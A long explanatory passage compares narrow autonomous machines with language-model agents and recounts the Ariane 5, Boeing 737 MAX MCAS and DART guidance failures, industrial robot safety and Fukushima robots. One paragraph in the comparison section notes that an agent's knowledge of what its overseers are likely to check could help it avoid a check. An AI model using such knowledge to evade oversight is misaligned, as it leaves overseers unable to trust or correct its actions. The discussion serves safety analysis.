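*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues for building AI tools instead of AGI, adds a third property, intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks. Aguirre defines AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A chess engine is not general enough to qualify, and a chatbot that waits for each question is not autonomous enough. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that only humans combined all three.

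The three properties are separate, but competence limits how much autonomy is useful. Suppose a job has 20 steps, an error at any step ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent finishes the job correctly with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so few people would leave it to work alone. Aguirre thinks this kind of unreliability was the main reason early general models remained assistants. As reliability improves, developers have more reason to let the same models act on their own.

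Aguirre also distinguishes narrow from general AI by how predictable it is. A chess program's moves may surprise everyone, since anyone who could predict them could play as well as it does, but it will only play chess. People can predict its scope and the kind of thing it does, but not its particular results. With a general model, all three may be unpredictable. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it acquired abilities they neither intended nor foresaw.

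Training a language model on the single task of predicting words gives it broad abilities, because predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook, a court judgment and a computer program requires some grasp of chemistry, law and programming. This answers a common argument that language models are narrow because they have only one task.

### Four machines side by side

The table below compares four machines on features that affect how people can control them. The autopilot is basic and holds an aircraft's heading and altitude. The repair robot is the pipeline crawler with an added tool for grinding and coating thin spots. The taxi is a driverless car that carries passengers within a fixed service area. The agent is a current language model that can search the web, run code, query databases and send email.

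| | Autopilot | Repair robot | Driverless taxi | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How people set the goal** | A pilot enters numbers | Engineers set a thickness limit and a stretch of pipe | A passenger names a destination; developers fix the driving rules and priorities | A user writes a request in ordinary language, on top of a developer's standing instructions |
| **Available actions** | Moving the control surfaces | Driving, scanning, grinding, coating, stopping | Steering, braking, accelerating, signalling, asking for help | Whatever its tools allow, including programs it writes itself |
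| **Range of situations** | Flight within set limits | The inside of one type of pipe | Endlessly varied traffic, within the service area | Almost anything that someone can describe in text or images |
| **Learning and replanning** | Neither; it corrects errors by a fixed rule | Replans around obstacles; might adjust its tool from experience | Replans constantly; engineers update its software | Replans after each result; its trained model normally stays fixed |
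| **Representing its overseers** | No; it registers only their inputs | No, beyond waiting for an approval signal | Slightly; it can ask remote staff for help | Yes; it can draw on information about what they know, want and are likely to check |

The systems in the table have no simple ranking. The taxi meets far more varied situations than the repair robot, but engineers can still list nearly everything that either machine can do. They can't make such a list for an agent that writes and runs its own programs. The agent also has the least exact goal. A heading of 270 degrees needs no interpretation, while "tidy up my inbox" could mean sorting messages, archiving them or deleting them.

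Learning doesn't neatly separate narrow systems from general AI. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) compares a robotic gripper with an autonomous car. The gripper is simpler but learns more, in the sense that it updates the parameters of its grasping policy after each success or failure, whereas the car adapts its driving to conditions without changing its parameters.

The language-model agent is closer to the car. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a legal paper, points out that standard agents run on a model whose internal numbers, or weights, do not change while it works. When such an agent appears to remember last week's conversation, software has usually found the old text in a database and added it to the model's input. The stored text can change the agent's behaviour a great deal, but an engineer can read or delete it, which is much harder to do with something a model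 has learned in its weights.

The last row of the table shows where the agent differs most from the other systems. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reviews an old distinction between reactive designs, which respond to conditions by rule, and deliberative ones, which hold an internal picture of their surroundings. The autopilot is close to the reactive end. If the pilot pulls on the control column, the autopilot registers a force but has no representation of a person who might be worried or mistaken. The taxi needs a much more detailed picture of its surroundings, including predictions of what other road users will do, but it can drive well without any model of what its remote staff believe.

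A language-model agent often works better when it knows something about its user. When the user acts as a consultant, according to Feng and colleagues, the agent should know something about the expertise and preferences the user can contribute, so that it asks the right questions at the right time. The same knowledge could help an agent avoid a check, though that doesn't mean it would have any reason to. An autopilot, by contrast, could not plan to get around its pilot.

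### A longer scale or a different kind of machine?

Some writers place general AI further along the same scales used to grade narrow machines. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) does this most literally, with levels that include fixed, scripted automation (Level 0), language-model agents (Level 1), AI that improves itself (Level 2), and full AGI (Level 4). Aguirre likewise describes the categories from narrow AI to superintelligence as points along continuous spectra.

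Systems differ by degree in how broad they are, how many steps they can take alone, and how varied the conditions they can handle are. Zheng and colleagues note that even the line between perceiving and reasoning is blurred. A driving system passes from one to the other without a clear boundary when it detects a cyclist, estimates the cyclist's speed and works out whether a collision is likely.

But these quantities don't rise together, so they don't form one scale. In the Kardashev-style levels, fixed automation needs an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work to count as Level 0, while a language-model agent needs only 0.5 on bounded tasks to reach Level 1. The agent ranks higher because it attempts harder work, even though it may need more help. Similarly, the Waymo car and ChatGPT-3.5 each score higher than the other on an important measure.

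Osmond and Jego reject the idea of a scale altogether. They criticise the EU's AI Act and the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for describing AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy". In their view, the change from a chatbot to an agent is a change of structure. A chatbot takes a prompt and returns text, and then stops. To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside a loop:

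1. The model generates text.
2. Ordinary software reads part of that text as a command, such as a database query.
3. The software executes the command.
4. It adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until some condition ends it.

They argue that a very advanced model without this loop has no agency, while an older, smaller model with the loop and permission to alter a database has a lot. A law aimed at the most advanced models, or at systems above a certain level, could therefore miss the ones that do damage. They worry in particular about rules that cover only "Level 4" and "Level 5" agents, since a Level 3 agent may already have both the loop and the tools.

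This is a fair criticism of laws based only on how capable a model is or how closely people watch it. It explains less well how general AI differs from narrow machines, because the thermostat, the autopilot, the repair robot and the taxi all depend on feedback loops too. Putting a language model in a loop makes it more like these older machines. Osmond and Jego describe a break between chatbots and agents, and narrow autonomous systems, including ones as old as the steam governor, belong with the agents.

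Autonomy can also vary once the loop is running. The developer has to decide how many cycles to allow, which tools to connect, and whether a person must approve a payment or a deletion. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition of agentic AI includes "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree.

A general agent seems to differ from a narrow system in the range of things that can pass through the loop. This may be only a large increase on any single dimension, but a large enough increase can make a method of control fail completely. An engineer can check both commands that a thermostat can give. The engineer can't check every combination of traffic and manoeuvre for the taxi, but can still test each type of manoeuvre. For an agent that writes its own programs, there is no complete list of types of action to test.

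### General models inside narrow products

General models now run inside products that do only one job, which makes it harder to classify machines as narrow or general. In one of Osmond and Jego's cases, the Bank of Singapore uses an agent to write reports on where clients' wealth came from. The agent starts when a staff member uploads the documents. General models also control robots. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a version of its general model Gemini that produces robot movements as well as text. The robot's reach and strength still limit what it can do, but people can give it ordinary-language instructions that no programmer listed in advance.

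CLARA, an automated assistant that telephones patients, shows what changes inside such a product. Porter and colleagues describe four versions:

- CLARA 1 follows a script to check for complications after one type of surgery, and uses a small language model to classify the patient's answers.
- CLARA 2 hands the conversation to a single large language model with written instructions.
- CLARA 3 combines large language models with fixed rules, so that developers can verify parts of its behaviour.
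- CLARA 4 uses several agents, which can also order tests, book scans and prescribe medicine.

A patient might not notice much difference between calls from CLARA 1 and CLARA 2, which Porter and colleagues score at 1 and 2 out of 5 for breadth. But every part of CLARA 1 is narrow, while CLARA 2 contains a model that could also discuss football or write a poem. CLARA 2 stays on the subject of the operation mainly because of its instructions.

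CLARA 4 has the widest range of actions and the closest human oversight of the four. It scores 1 for independence from oversight, while the others score 2. Yet it scores the maximum of 5 for independence from intervention, even though a clinician has to sign off on its follow-up tasks where regulations require it.

Instructions and permissions limit a general model in different ways. Osmond and Jego sometimes list both among the things that strictly bound an agent, but they also argue that asking a model to check whether its own actions are legal is no substitute for access controls. The second position is more convincing because a language model may fail to follow its instructions, especially in a conversation its developers did not expect. But CLARA 2 cannot issue a prescription, whatever text it produces, because it has no connection to a prescribing system.

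## How do guidance systems stay on course, and why have they failed?

A guidance system keeps a vehicle on a chosen path. It uses the same kind of feedback loop as a thermostat, with a rudder, nozzle or thruster in place of the furnace. But a ship or rocket is harder to control than a room's temperature because it keeps turning after the controls return to centre. The engineer Nicolas Minorsky published a mathematical analysis of this problem for ships in 1922.

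### Steering a ship

The simplest rule is to turn the rudder in proportion to the heading error. The trouble is that the ship is still swinging when the error reaches zero, so it overshoots. A good helmsman starts easing the rudder earlier. A rule with two terms does the same:

rudder angle = Kp × heading error − Kd × turning rate

Kp and Kd are fixed numbers, called gains, that the designer chooses. Suppose Kp is 1 and Kd is 10 seconds. A ship that is 10° off course and not yet turning gets 10° of rudder. If it is turning towards its course at 0.5° per second, the second term subtracts 5°, leaving 5° of rudder. When the ship is 3° off course and still turning at that rate, the rule gives 3 − 5 = −2°, a little opposite rudder to slow the turn.

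To predict the result, the designer also needs an equation for the ship. For a small, nimble vessel it might be:

10 × (change in turning rate each second) = 0.2 × rudder angle − turning rate

Each degree of rudder then eventually produces a turn of 0.2° per second, and the vessel gets about two-thirds of the way to that rate in ten seconds. Combining the two equations, for a vessel that starts 10° off course and not turning, gives the error after t seconds:

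heading error = 10 × (2e^(−t/10) − e^(−t/5)) degrees

The turn is fastest after about 7 seconds, at 0.5° per second. After 30 seconds the error is down to 1°, and the vessel never crosses its intended course. With Kd set to zero, the vessel would be 3° off on the other side after 24 seconds and would then swing back and forth in smaller arcs. The designer can calculate all this before the vessel leaves harbour. The equations are linear, so doubling the initial error doubles every later error, until the rudder reaches its stop.

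But the prediction holds only if the equations describe the real ship. If the ship slows down, the rudder has less effect and the 0.2 is wrong. If the turning-rate sensor reads 0.5° per second when the ship is going straight, the ship settles 5° off course, because a real error of 5° cancels the false reading. A steady crosswind also leaves an error, as a hill did for the car on cruise control. Minorsky's analysis also covered a third term, which adds up past errors and can remove these steady errors. It can't correct a faulty compass, so the controller would still hold the wrong heading.

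In each of these cases, the controller computes exactly what its designer specified. The controllers also did so in three of the best-documented guidance failures, which involved a rocket, an airliner and a spacecraft.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which works out the rocket's orientation and motion using gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The main computer uses these readings to swivel the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software, so that the main computer could switch to the spare if the active one failed.

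The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the sensors on the launch pad and computed nothing meaningful after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a fresh alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same.

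While it ran, this part of the program converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large. The rest took less than three seconds:

1. The conversion produced an error in the spare unit. Its specification required it to report any such error, store a record of it and shut down its processor, which it did 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine.
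2. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, and sent diagnostic data to the main computer.
3. The main computer interpreted the diagnostic data as flight data, and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
4. The rocket tilted more than 20° to the oncoming air and broke up at about 39 seconds.

Nobody on the ground could have helped in that time, and restarting the units was not an option because the orientation is too hard to recalculate after a shutdown.

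The engineers had looked for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80%, and reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin made the other three safe. This was true of the velocity value on Ariane 4's trajectory, but nobody checked it against Ariane 5's, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

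A full simulation could still have caught the problem. The project ran many simulations, but with software models in place of the real units, partly because the test electronics could not reproduce the precision of the real sensors. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the project's reasons as technically valid but still thought the decision wrong, since a less precise test with the real units would have covered more of what mattered. When investigators later ran the actual software with the actual trajectory, it failed as it had in flight.

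The board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, testing with real equipment and realistic flight data, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best estimate. It also objected to the programme's focus on random component failures. Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense after such a failure, because the spare is probably healthy. In this case, both units had working components but shared a faulty design.

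### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the controls felt at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), partly so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors and pilots would not need new simulator training. MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

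The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. On 29 October 2018, the one it was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21° too high. A repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the sensor, and an engineer had fitted it the day before. Once the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain used the electric trim switch on the control wheel to move the stabiliser back. This reset MCAS, but the reading was still too high, so five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

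The captain countered these repeated movements for some time, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim corrections were too small. The stabiliser moved further nose-down with each cycle until the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, and the aircraft still descended. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after take-off in very similar circumstances. That crash killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

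MCAS became much more powerful during development. Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6° of stabiliser movement, but raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more at low speeds. The stabiliser could move only 4.2° in the nose-down direction, so a single activation could now use more than half of that range, up from a seventh, and two uncorrected activations could use all of it. But when Boeing studied unwanted activations in a simulator, it tested only 0.6° of movement. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one because pilots would use trim to correct each one. Boeing also failed to update the main safety document for the stabiliser, so the specialists at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not have known about the higher limit.

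Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, the second-lowest of four grades. That grade allowed a probability of one in 100,000 and did not require a detailed fault analysis. The next grade up, "hazardous", allows only one in ten million, which in practice usually means two sensors. The lower grade depended on the assumption that pilots would react within about three seconds and then trim the aircraft fully.

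The previous flight provides unusually direct evidence about that assumption, because a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. They then trimmed by hand and landed safely. The accident crew could have done the same, so the aircraft did have a working control point. But the manuals and training did not mention MCAS. The checklist that called for those switches described a stabiliser that moved continuously, while MCAS moved it in separate bursts. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not do so while MCAS was active.

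The bad sensor also made the pilots' job harder by setting off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column for most of the flight and by corrupting the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. An alert should have told the pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake it worked only on planes with an optional display, which only about 20% of airlines had bought.

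Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed. The argument is strong for pilot reactions, since Boeing had followed the FAA's own guidance on them. It doesn't apply to the outdated safety document, because Boeing did not submit the paperwork that the existing process required.

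In the revised design, MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if their readings differ by 5.5° or more. It acts only once each time that angle rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. Ethiopia's final report gave the activation of MCAS as the probable cause of the second crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) published its own comments because the Ethiopian investigators had left them out of the report.

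### The DART spacecraft

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) on 15 April 2005. The $110 million spacecraft was supposed to spend a day approaching and manoeuvring around the MUBLCOM satellite without help from the ground. It ran into the satellite after less than 11 hours.

Like most spacecraft, DART kept a running estimate of its position and speed and corrected it with sensor measurements. In simplified form, the correction works like this:

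new estimate = old estimate + gain × (measurement − old estimate)

A gain near 1 makes the estimate follow the sensors closely, and a gain near 0 leaves it almost unchanged. If DART's estimate and measurements drifted too far apart, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, that receiver's velocity measurement was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. Without correction, such an error adds up to 108 metres in three minutes. Each new estimate therefore drifted away from the measurements too, and the software reset about every three minutes for the whole mission. DART kept firing its thrusters to correct path errors that were partly imaginary.

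The team had several chances to prevent this. The velocity error was a known bug, but nobody had installed the fix, and most of the team didn't know that the software would use that measurement. The preflight tests used a simulated receiver that measured velocity perfectly, so they didn't reproduce the error. Late in development, the engineers lowered the gain but didn't test the change properly because they were under pressure to keep the launch date. The NASA investigators found that the cycle of resets would have stopped with the original gain.

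The collision required one more error. DART had a laser-based sensor that could measure its distance to the satellite at close range, but only after the spacecraft had passed through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind MUBLCOM, with a radius of 6.3 metres. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on, the sensor gave an increasingly accurate direction to the satellite but no distance, so DART steered straight at it. A collision-avoidance function activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact, but it relied on the same navigation data. At impact, those data put DART 130 metres from the satellite and retreating at 0.3 metres per second, when it was actually approaching at 1.5 metres per second.

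People had far more time to intervene here than in the other two accidents. Ground staff noticed the navigation problem before DART began its close approach, and then watched it use too much fuel. But they could not send it commands, because the designers had left out a command link. The designers thought omitting one fitted the aim of demonstrating autonomy. In ISO/IEC's terms, the spacecraft could report its state, at least in part, but could not accept instructions. A single command to back away would probably have prevented the accident, although the false position data might have delayed a decision to send it.

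Both spacecraft survived, and MUBLCOM resumed operating after its computer restarted. The investigators recommended that later missions use collision sensors that are completely independent of the main navigation sensors, and that engineers check simulations as rigorously as the flight software. They also wanted fault analyses to consider sensors that work badly, because DART's had concentrated on sensors that stop working altogether. Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, said that avoiding any one of the errors would have prevented the mishap (SpaceNews, 2006).

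### Shared faults and shared backups

In all three machines, the code ran as written, but people had made wrong assumptions about its inputs or surroundings. Testing a program against its specification can't find this kind of mistake if the specification contains it. Ariane 5's specification did, because it left out the rocket's trajectory. A hidden assumption about how long a computer would run between restarts also led to a fatal timing error in the Patriot air-defence system. DART is a partial exception, because its specification correctly required the navigation system to tolerate velocity errors of up to 2 metres per second, but the software could not handle an error of 0.6.

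These systems also had more authority than the evidence justified. A single burst of meaningless data swung Ariane 5's nozzles to their limits. DART could keep approaching a satellite without a reliable measurement of the distance. MCAS is the clearest case, because Boeing quadrupled its authority while relying on tests of the weaker version.

The backups failed because they were not independent of the systems they backed up. If a guidance unit fails on one flight in 1,000, two units that fail independently will both fail on only one flight in a million. But if both units share a design error and receive the same input, they will fail together when that input triggers the error, and the second unit gives no protection against it. This happened on Ariane 5, and DART's collision avoidance had much the same weakness. The pilots were the backup for MCAS, but they also depended on the faulty sensor,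 which produced false warnings and readings that distracted them. Separately, pilots may lose skill by relying on automation.

An independent second sensor helps, but when two sensors disagree, their readings don't show which one is wrong. MCAS can stay off in that case because pilots can fly a 737 without it. A rocket can't fly without orientation data, so the Ariane board wanted a doubtful sensor to keep sending its best estimate. Engineers can also add a simple monitor that overrides the main controller near a safety limit, but a monitor that reads the same bad sensor would have the same problem as DART's collision avoidance.

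## How are maintenance and industrial robots kept safe around people?

A factory robot can kill somebody while following its path exactly, whereas a guidance system becomes dangerous when it leaves its path. A basic industrial arm cannot detect people, so it moves parts with the same force whether or not anyone is in the way. For decades, engineers dealt with this mainly by keeping people out of its reach.

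### Fences and padlocks

Industrial robots traditionally work in a robot cell, a fenced area with a gate. A switch called an interlock stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. Closing the gate should not restart the robot, in case a person is still inside, so someone has to press a reset button outside the fence. For longer jobs, a worker turns off the main power switch, locks it with a personal padlock and keeps the key, so that a colleague can't start the machine by mistake.

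This works well during normal production, when nobody has a reason to go inside the fence. But repair and programming bring people inside, often with the power on, because some of the work can't be done with the robot locked off. A technician may need to watch a gripper close up to find out why it keeps dropping parts, and a programmer teaching the arm a new position has to check that the gripper lines up with the part.

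Jams are especially deceptive because the arm may be motionless only because its program is waiting for a signal. If someone wipes dust off a sensor or pulls out the stuck part, the signal arrives and the arm resumes its cycle with the person beside it.

The usual compromise is a hand-held control with an enabling switch. The arm moves slowly, and only while the person holds the switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the arm, because a frightened person might do either. This gives control to the person in most danger, but it only helps people who pick up the device before entering the robot's work area.

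### The injury record

The first robot-related death in the United States happened at a car plant in 1979 (Layne, 2023, *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*). An arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the worker for another 30 minutes. In 1984, a die-casting operator entered a robot's cell without shutting off the power, and the robot pinned the operator against a steel safety bar. The operator had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, so inexperience doesn't explain the accident well.

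Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 such deaths in 26 years. Of these, 34 involved robots that stay in one place. In 32 of the 41, a robot moving under its own power struck or otherwise made contact with the person.

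At least 24 of the 41 people (58.5%) died while somebody was doing maintenance on the robot. The true share may be higher because many of the older descriptions are very short. The descriptions give the type of maintenance in 17 of the 24 cases, and 12 of those were unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, but Layne thinks better record-keeping could explain the difference.

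The total is also uncertain. Layne expects that the keyword search missed some deaths, and the trade magazine EHS Today reported an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 between 1992 and 2015, which is 20 more deaths in a shorter period. Different definitions of a robot may explain part of the gap.

Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each five- or six-year period, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 a year to 400,000. The risk per robot has therefore probably fallen, although worldwide installations are only a rough guide to the number of robots in American factories.

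Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. The largest American dataset, in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,076 claims. About 85% involved only medical care or no more than a week off work. One claim was for a death. Six people were left permanently unable to work, and their claims made up about half of the total cost.

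Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they counted claims rather than claims per robot or per hour worked, so the data can't separate the effect of better standards from that of changes in the workforce. They also classed three-quarters of the claims as involving collaboration between a worker and a robot. This category seems to include ordinary welding and material handling, so it shows little about newer robots designed for shared workspaces.

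At least 202 of the Ohio claims involved a robot with its power off. Locking off the power prevents the arm from starting, but a worker can still fall over it or strain their back lifting one of its parts.

### Working without a fence

Fences take up space and prevent a person and a robot from working on the same object. In 2016, ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for using robots without fences. ISO (2025) has since moved most of it into the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation and use. Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223, according to the American standards body ANSI.

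Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot", although manufacturers sell many machines under that name. ISO's reason is that only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can be tested as safe for collaboration. The same arm might carry a hot metal bolt in one factory and a box of paper tissues in another. ISO uses these loads to show that size is a poor guide to danger.

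The standard covers three methods for sharing a space:

- *Hand-guided control*: a person moves the arm by directing it by hand.
- *Power and force limiting*: the robot may touch people, but its design and controls keep the contact gentle enough not to injure them. ISO gives separate limits for a brief knock and for contact that traps part of the body.
- *Speed and separation monitoring*: sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it.

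How well force limiting protects people depends heavily on the tool, because a small force on a sharp point can still pierce skin. The German Aerospace Center used lamb tissue and artificial skin to test a lightweight robot arm holding tools such as screwdrivers and knives. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports that the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue when the arm's collision detection was off.

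### How far away is safe?

Speed and separation monitoring avoids that problem by preventing contact while the robot is moving. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes the monitor as an external system that observes the workcell. It can therefore stop the robot whatever the robot's own program is doing.

The monitor has to act early enough for the robot to stop before the person arrives. In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, the protective distance is the sum of six terms. Grouping the last three as margins gives:

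protective distance = person's travel + robot's travel before braking + robot's stopping distance + margins

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while its arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs another 0.3 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The margins total 0.2 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
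|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the system reacts and the arm stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | Measured | 0.20 m |
| Margins | Chosen | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | | **1.14 m** |

If the person comes closer than 1.14 metres, the robot has to brake. More than half of this distance comes from the person's movement. Every extra tenth of a second of sensor delay adds 0.26 metres, because the person and the arm are both still moving.

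The robot can slow down before it reaches the limit. If it slows to 0.5 metres per second and brakes just as hard, its stopping time halves to 0.15 seconds and its stopping distance falls to a quarter, 0.05 metres. The protective distance is then 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.70 metres. A robot that slows down as people approach can therefore keep working while they are much closer.

The result is only as accurate as its inputs. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the arm stops, so they would hit it while it was still moving. The margins allow for human reach and for uncertainty about the positions of the robot and the person. The robot's position is usually accurate to about 0.1 millimetres, so most of the uncertainty is about the person's position. A margin of 0.2 metres would be far too small if the scanner detected a person's body but missed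 an outstretched arm. If the scanner got the person's position completely wrong, the robot would have much the same problem as DART, whose collision avoidance relied on false position data.

The method also assumes that a moving robot is hazardous and a stationary one is safe, as Clara Vu of Veo Robotics explained to Automation World. This is usually reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor. But the method offers little to a technician who has to stand next to a moving gripper to find a fault, because the monitor would keep the robot still while anyone was inside the protective distance. The technician still needs the enabling switch and, for work that doesn't require movement, the padlock.

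### Robots at Fukushima Daiichi

Other robots work where no person could survive for long. Three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. The radiation near the melted fuel is still fatally high, so operators steer inspection and repair robots remotely. The robots are unlikely to hit anyone, so the main problems are keeping control of them and getting them out.

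Many of these robots trail a cable. It can carry power, commands and pictures where concrete and steel would block a radio signal, and it may also serve as a rope for pulling the robot back. But the robot has to drag the cable around every corner, and the cable can snag. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Robots to the Rescue* lists dependence on a cable among the serious constraints on the company's robots at nuclear sites.

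Radiation can also destroy the electronics. Fortune (2013) reported that American robots donated to the plant and a Japanese robot called Quince were missing, and that people were doing some of the most dangerous work instead. A local councillor described untrained labourers scooping up radioactive water with dustpans.

In April 2015, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operates the Fukushima Daiichi plant, sent the first robot into one of the damaged containment vessels, the structures that surround the reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *Robot enters Fukushima Daiichi unit 1 containment vessel*, the 7.5-kilogram machine had a 40-metre cable and could change shape to fit through a 10-centimetre pipe. Nextgov's *Two Shape-Shifting Robots Now Stranded for Eternity Inside Fukushima’s Radioactive Ruins* (2015) reports that it got stuck about ten metres in.

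The robot had inspected 14 of its 18 planned points by then. IBTimes UK reported that the operators tried to recover it over a weekend before TEPCO decided to cut its cable. TEPCO also postponed sending in a second robot, even though it was due to use a different entrance. The second robot later completed its mission, but TEPCO had to leave it inside as well because radiation had damaged its camera, according to Gizmodo's *Two Malfunctioning Robots Are Now Stuck Inside the Fukushima Reactor*.

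In 2017, debris stopped a Toshiba robot nicknamed Scorpion inside the No. 2 reactor. Engineers gave up two hours into the ten-hour mission and cut the robot's cable by remote control, according to The Guardian's *Dying robots and failing hope* (2017). BloombergNEF reported that the robot stopped three metres short of a grate where it could have looked for the melted fuel.

All three robots ended up in something like a safe state, since a robot that no longer works can't hurt anyone inside a sealed vessel. But a robot that stops in a narrow passage can block the next one. If a lawnmower's radio link fails, someone can run across the garden to reach it, but this machine was so hard to reach that TEPCO abandoned it.

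A slow link causes a different problem because the robot keeps moving during the delay. If the round trip for pictures and commands takes two seconds, a robot moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 0.2 metres between filming an obstacle and receiving the order to stop. It travels further while the operator reacts. Operators can move the robot a little at a time and wait for a new picture, which is safe but slow. Designers can also make the robot stop by itself when it touches something, as MIT researchers did in the 1970s with the arm that unscrewed a nut.

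If the link fails completely, the robot has to follow an instruction already stored on board. The simplest is to stop. Going back the way it came might save the robot, but only if its sensors work and the route is still open.

The later Fukushima missions were extremely cautious. For the first attempt to collect melted fuel, in 2024, TEPCO planned a round trip of about two weeks to fetch less than three grams, according to ABC News' *A robot begins removal of melted fuel from the Fukushima nuclear plant*. The robot had to move precisely to avoid getting stuck as others had. Operators steered it from another building, but workers on site still had to help install it and keep it running, so TEPCO limited the work to two hours a day because of the radiation risk to them.

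TEPCO had collected about 0.9 grams of debris from the Fukushima plant in two rounds by October 2026, as Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* reports. About 880 tons of hazardous material remain, and TEPCO does not expect to start large-scale removal before 2037, according to AFP's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026).

On 2 October 2026, TEPCO began using a remote-controlled arm that weighs 4.6 tonnes and extends to 22 metres. It had postponed the arm's use four times, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). The arm can reach a wider area than the device TEPCO used in 2024 and 2025, which worked like a fishing rod. Its first jobs include using high-pressure water to cut away rails and cables it could get caught on. Akira Ono, who heads the decommissioning, said in The Japan News' *Fukushima N-Plant Debris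 Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (2026) that the team had prepared for risks such as operational failures.

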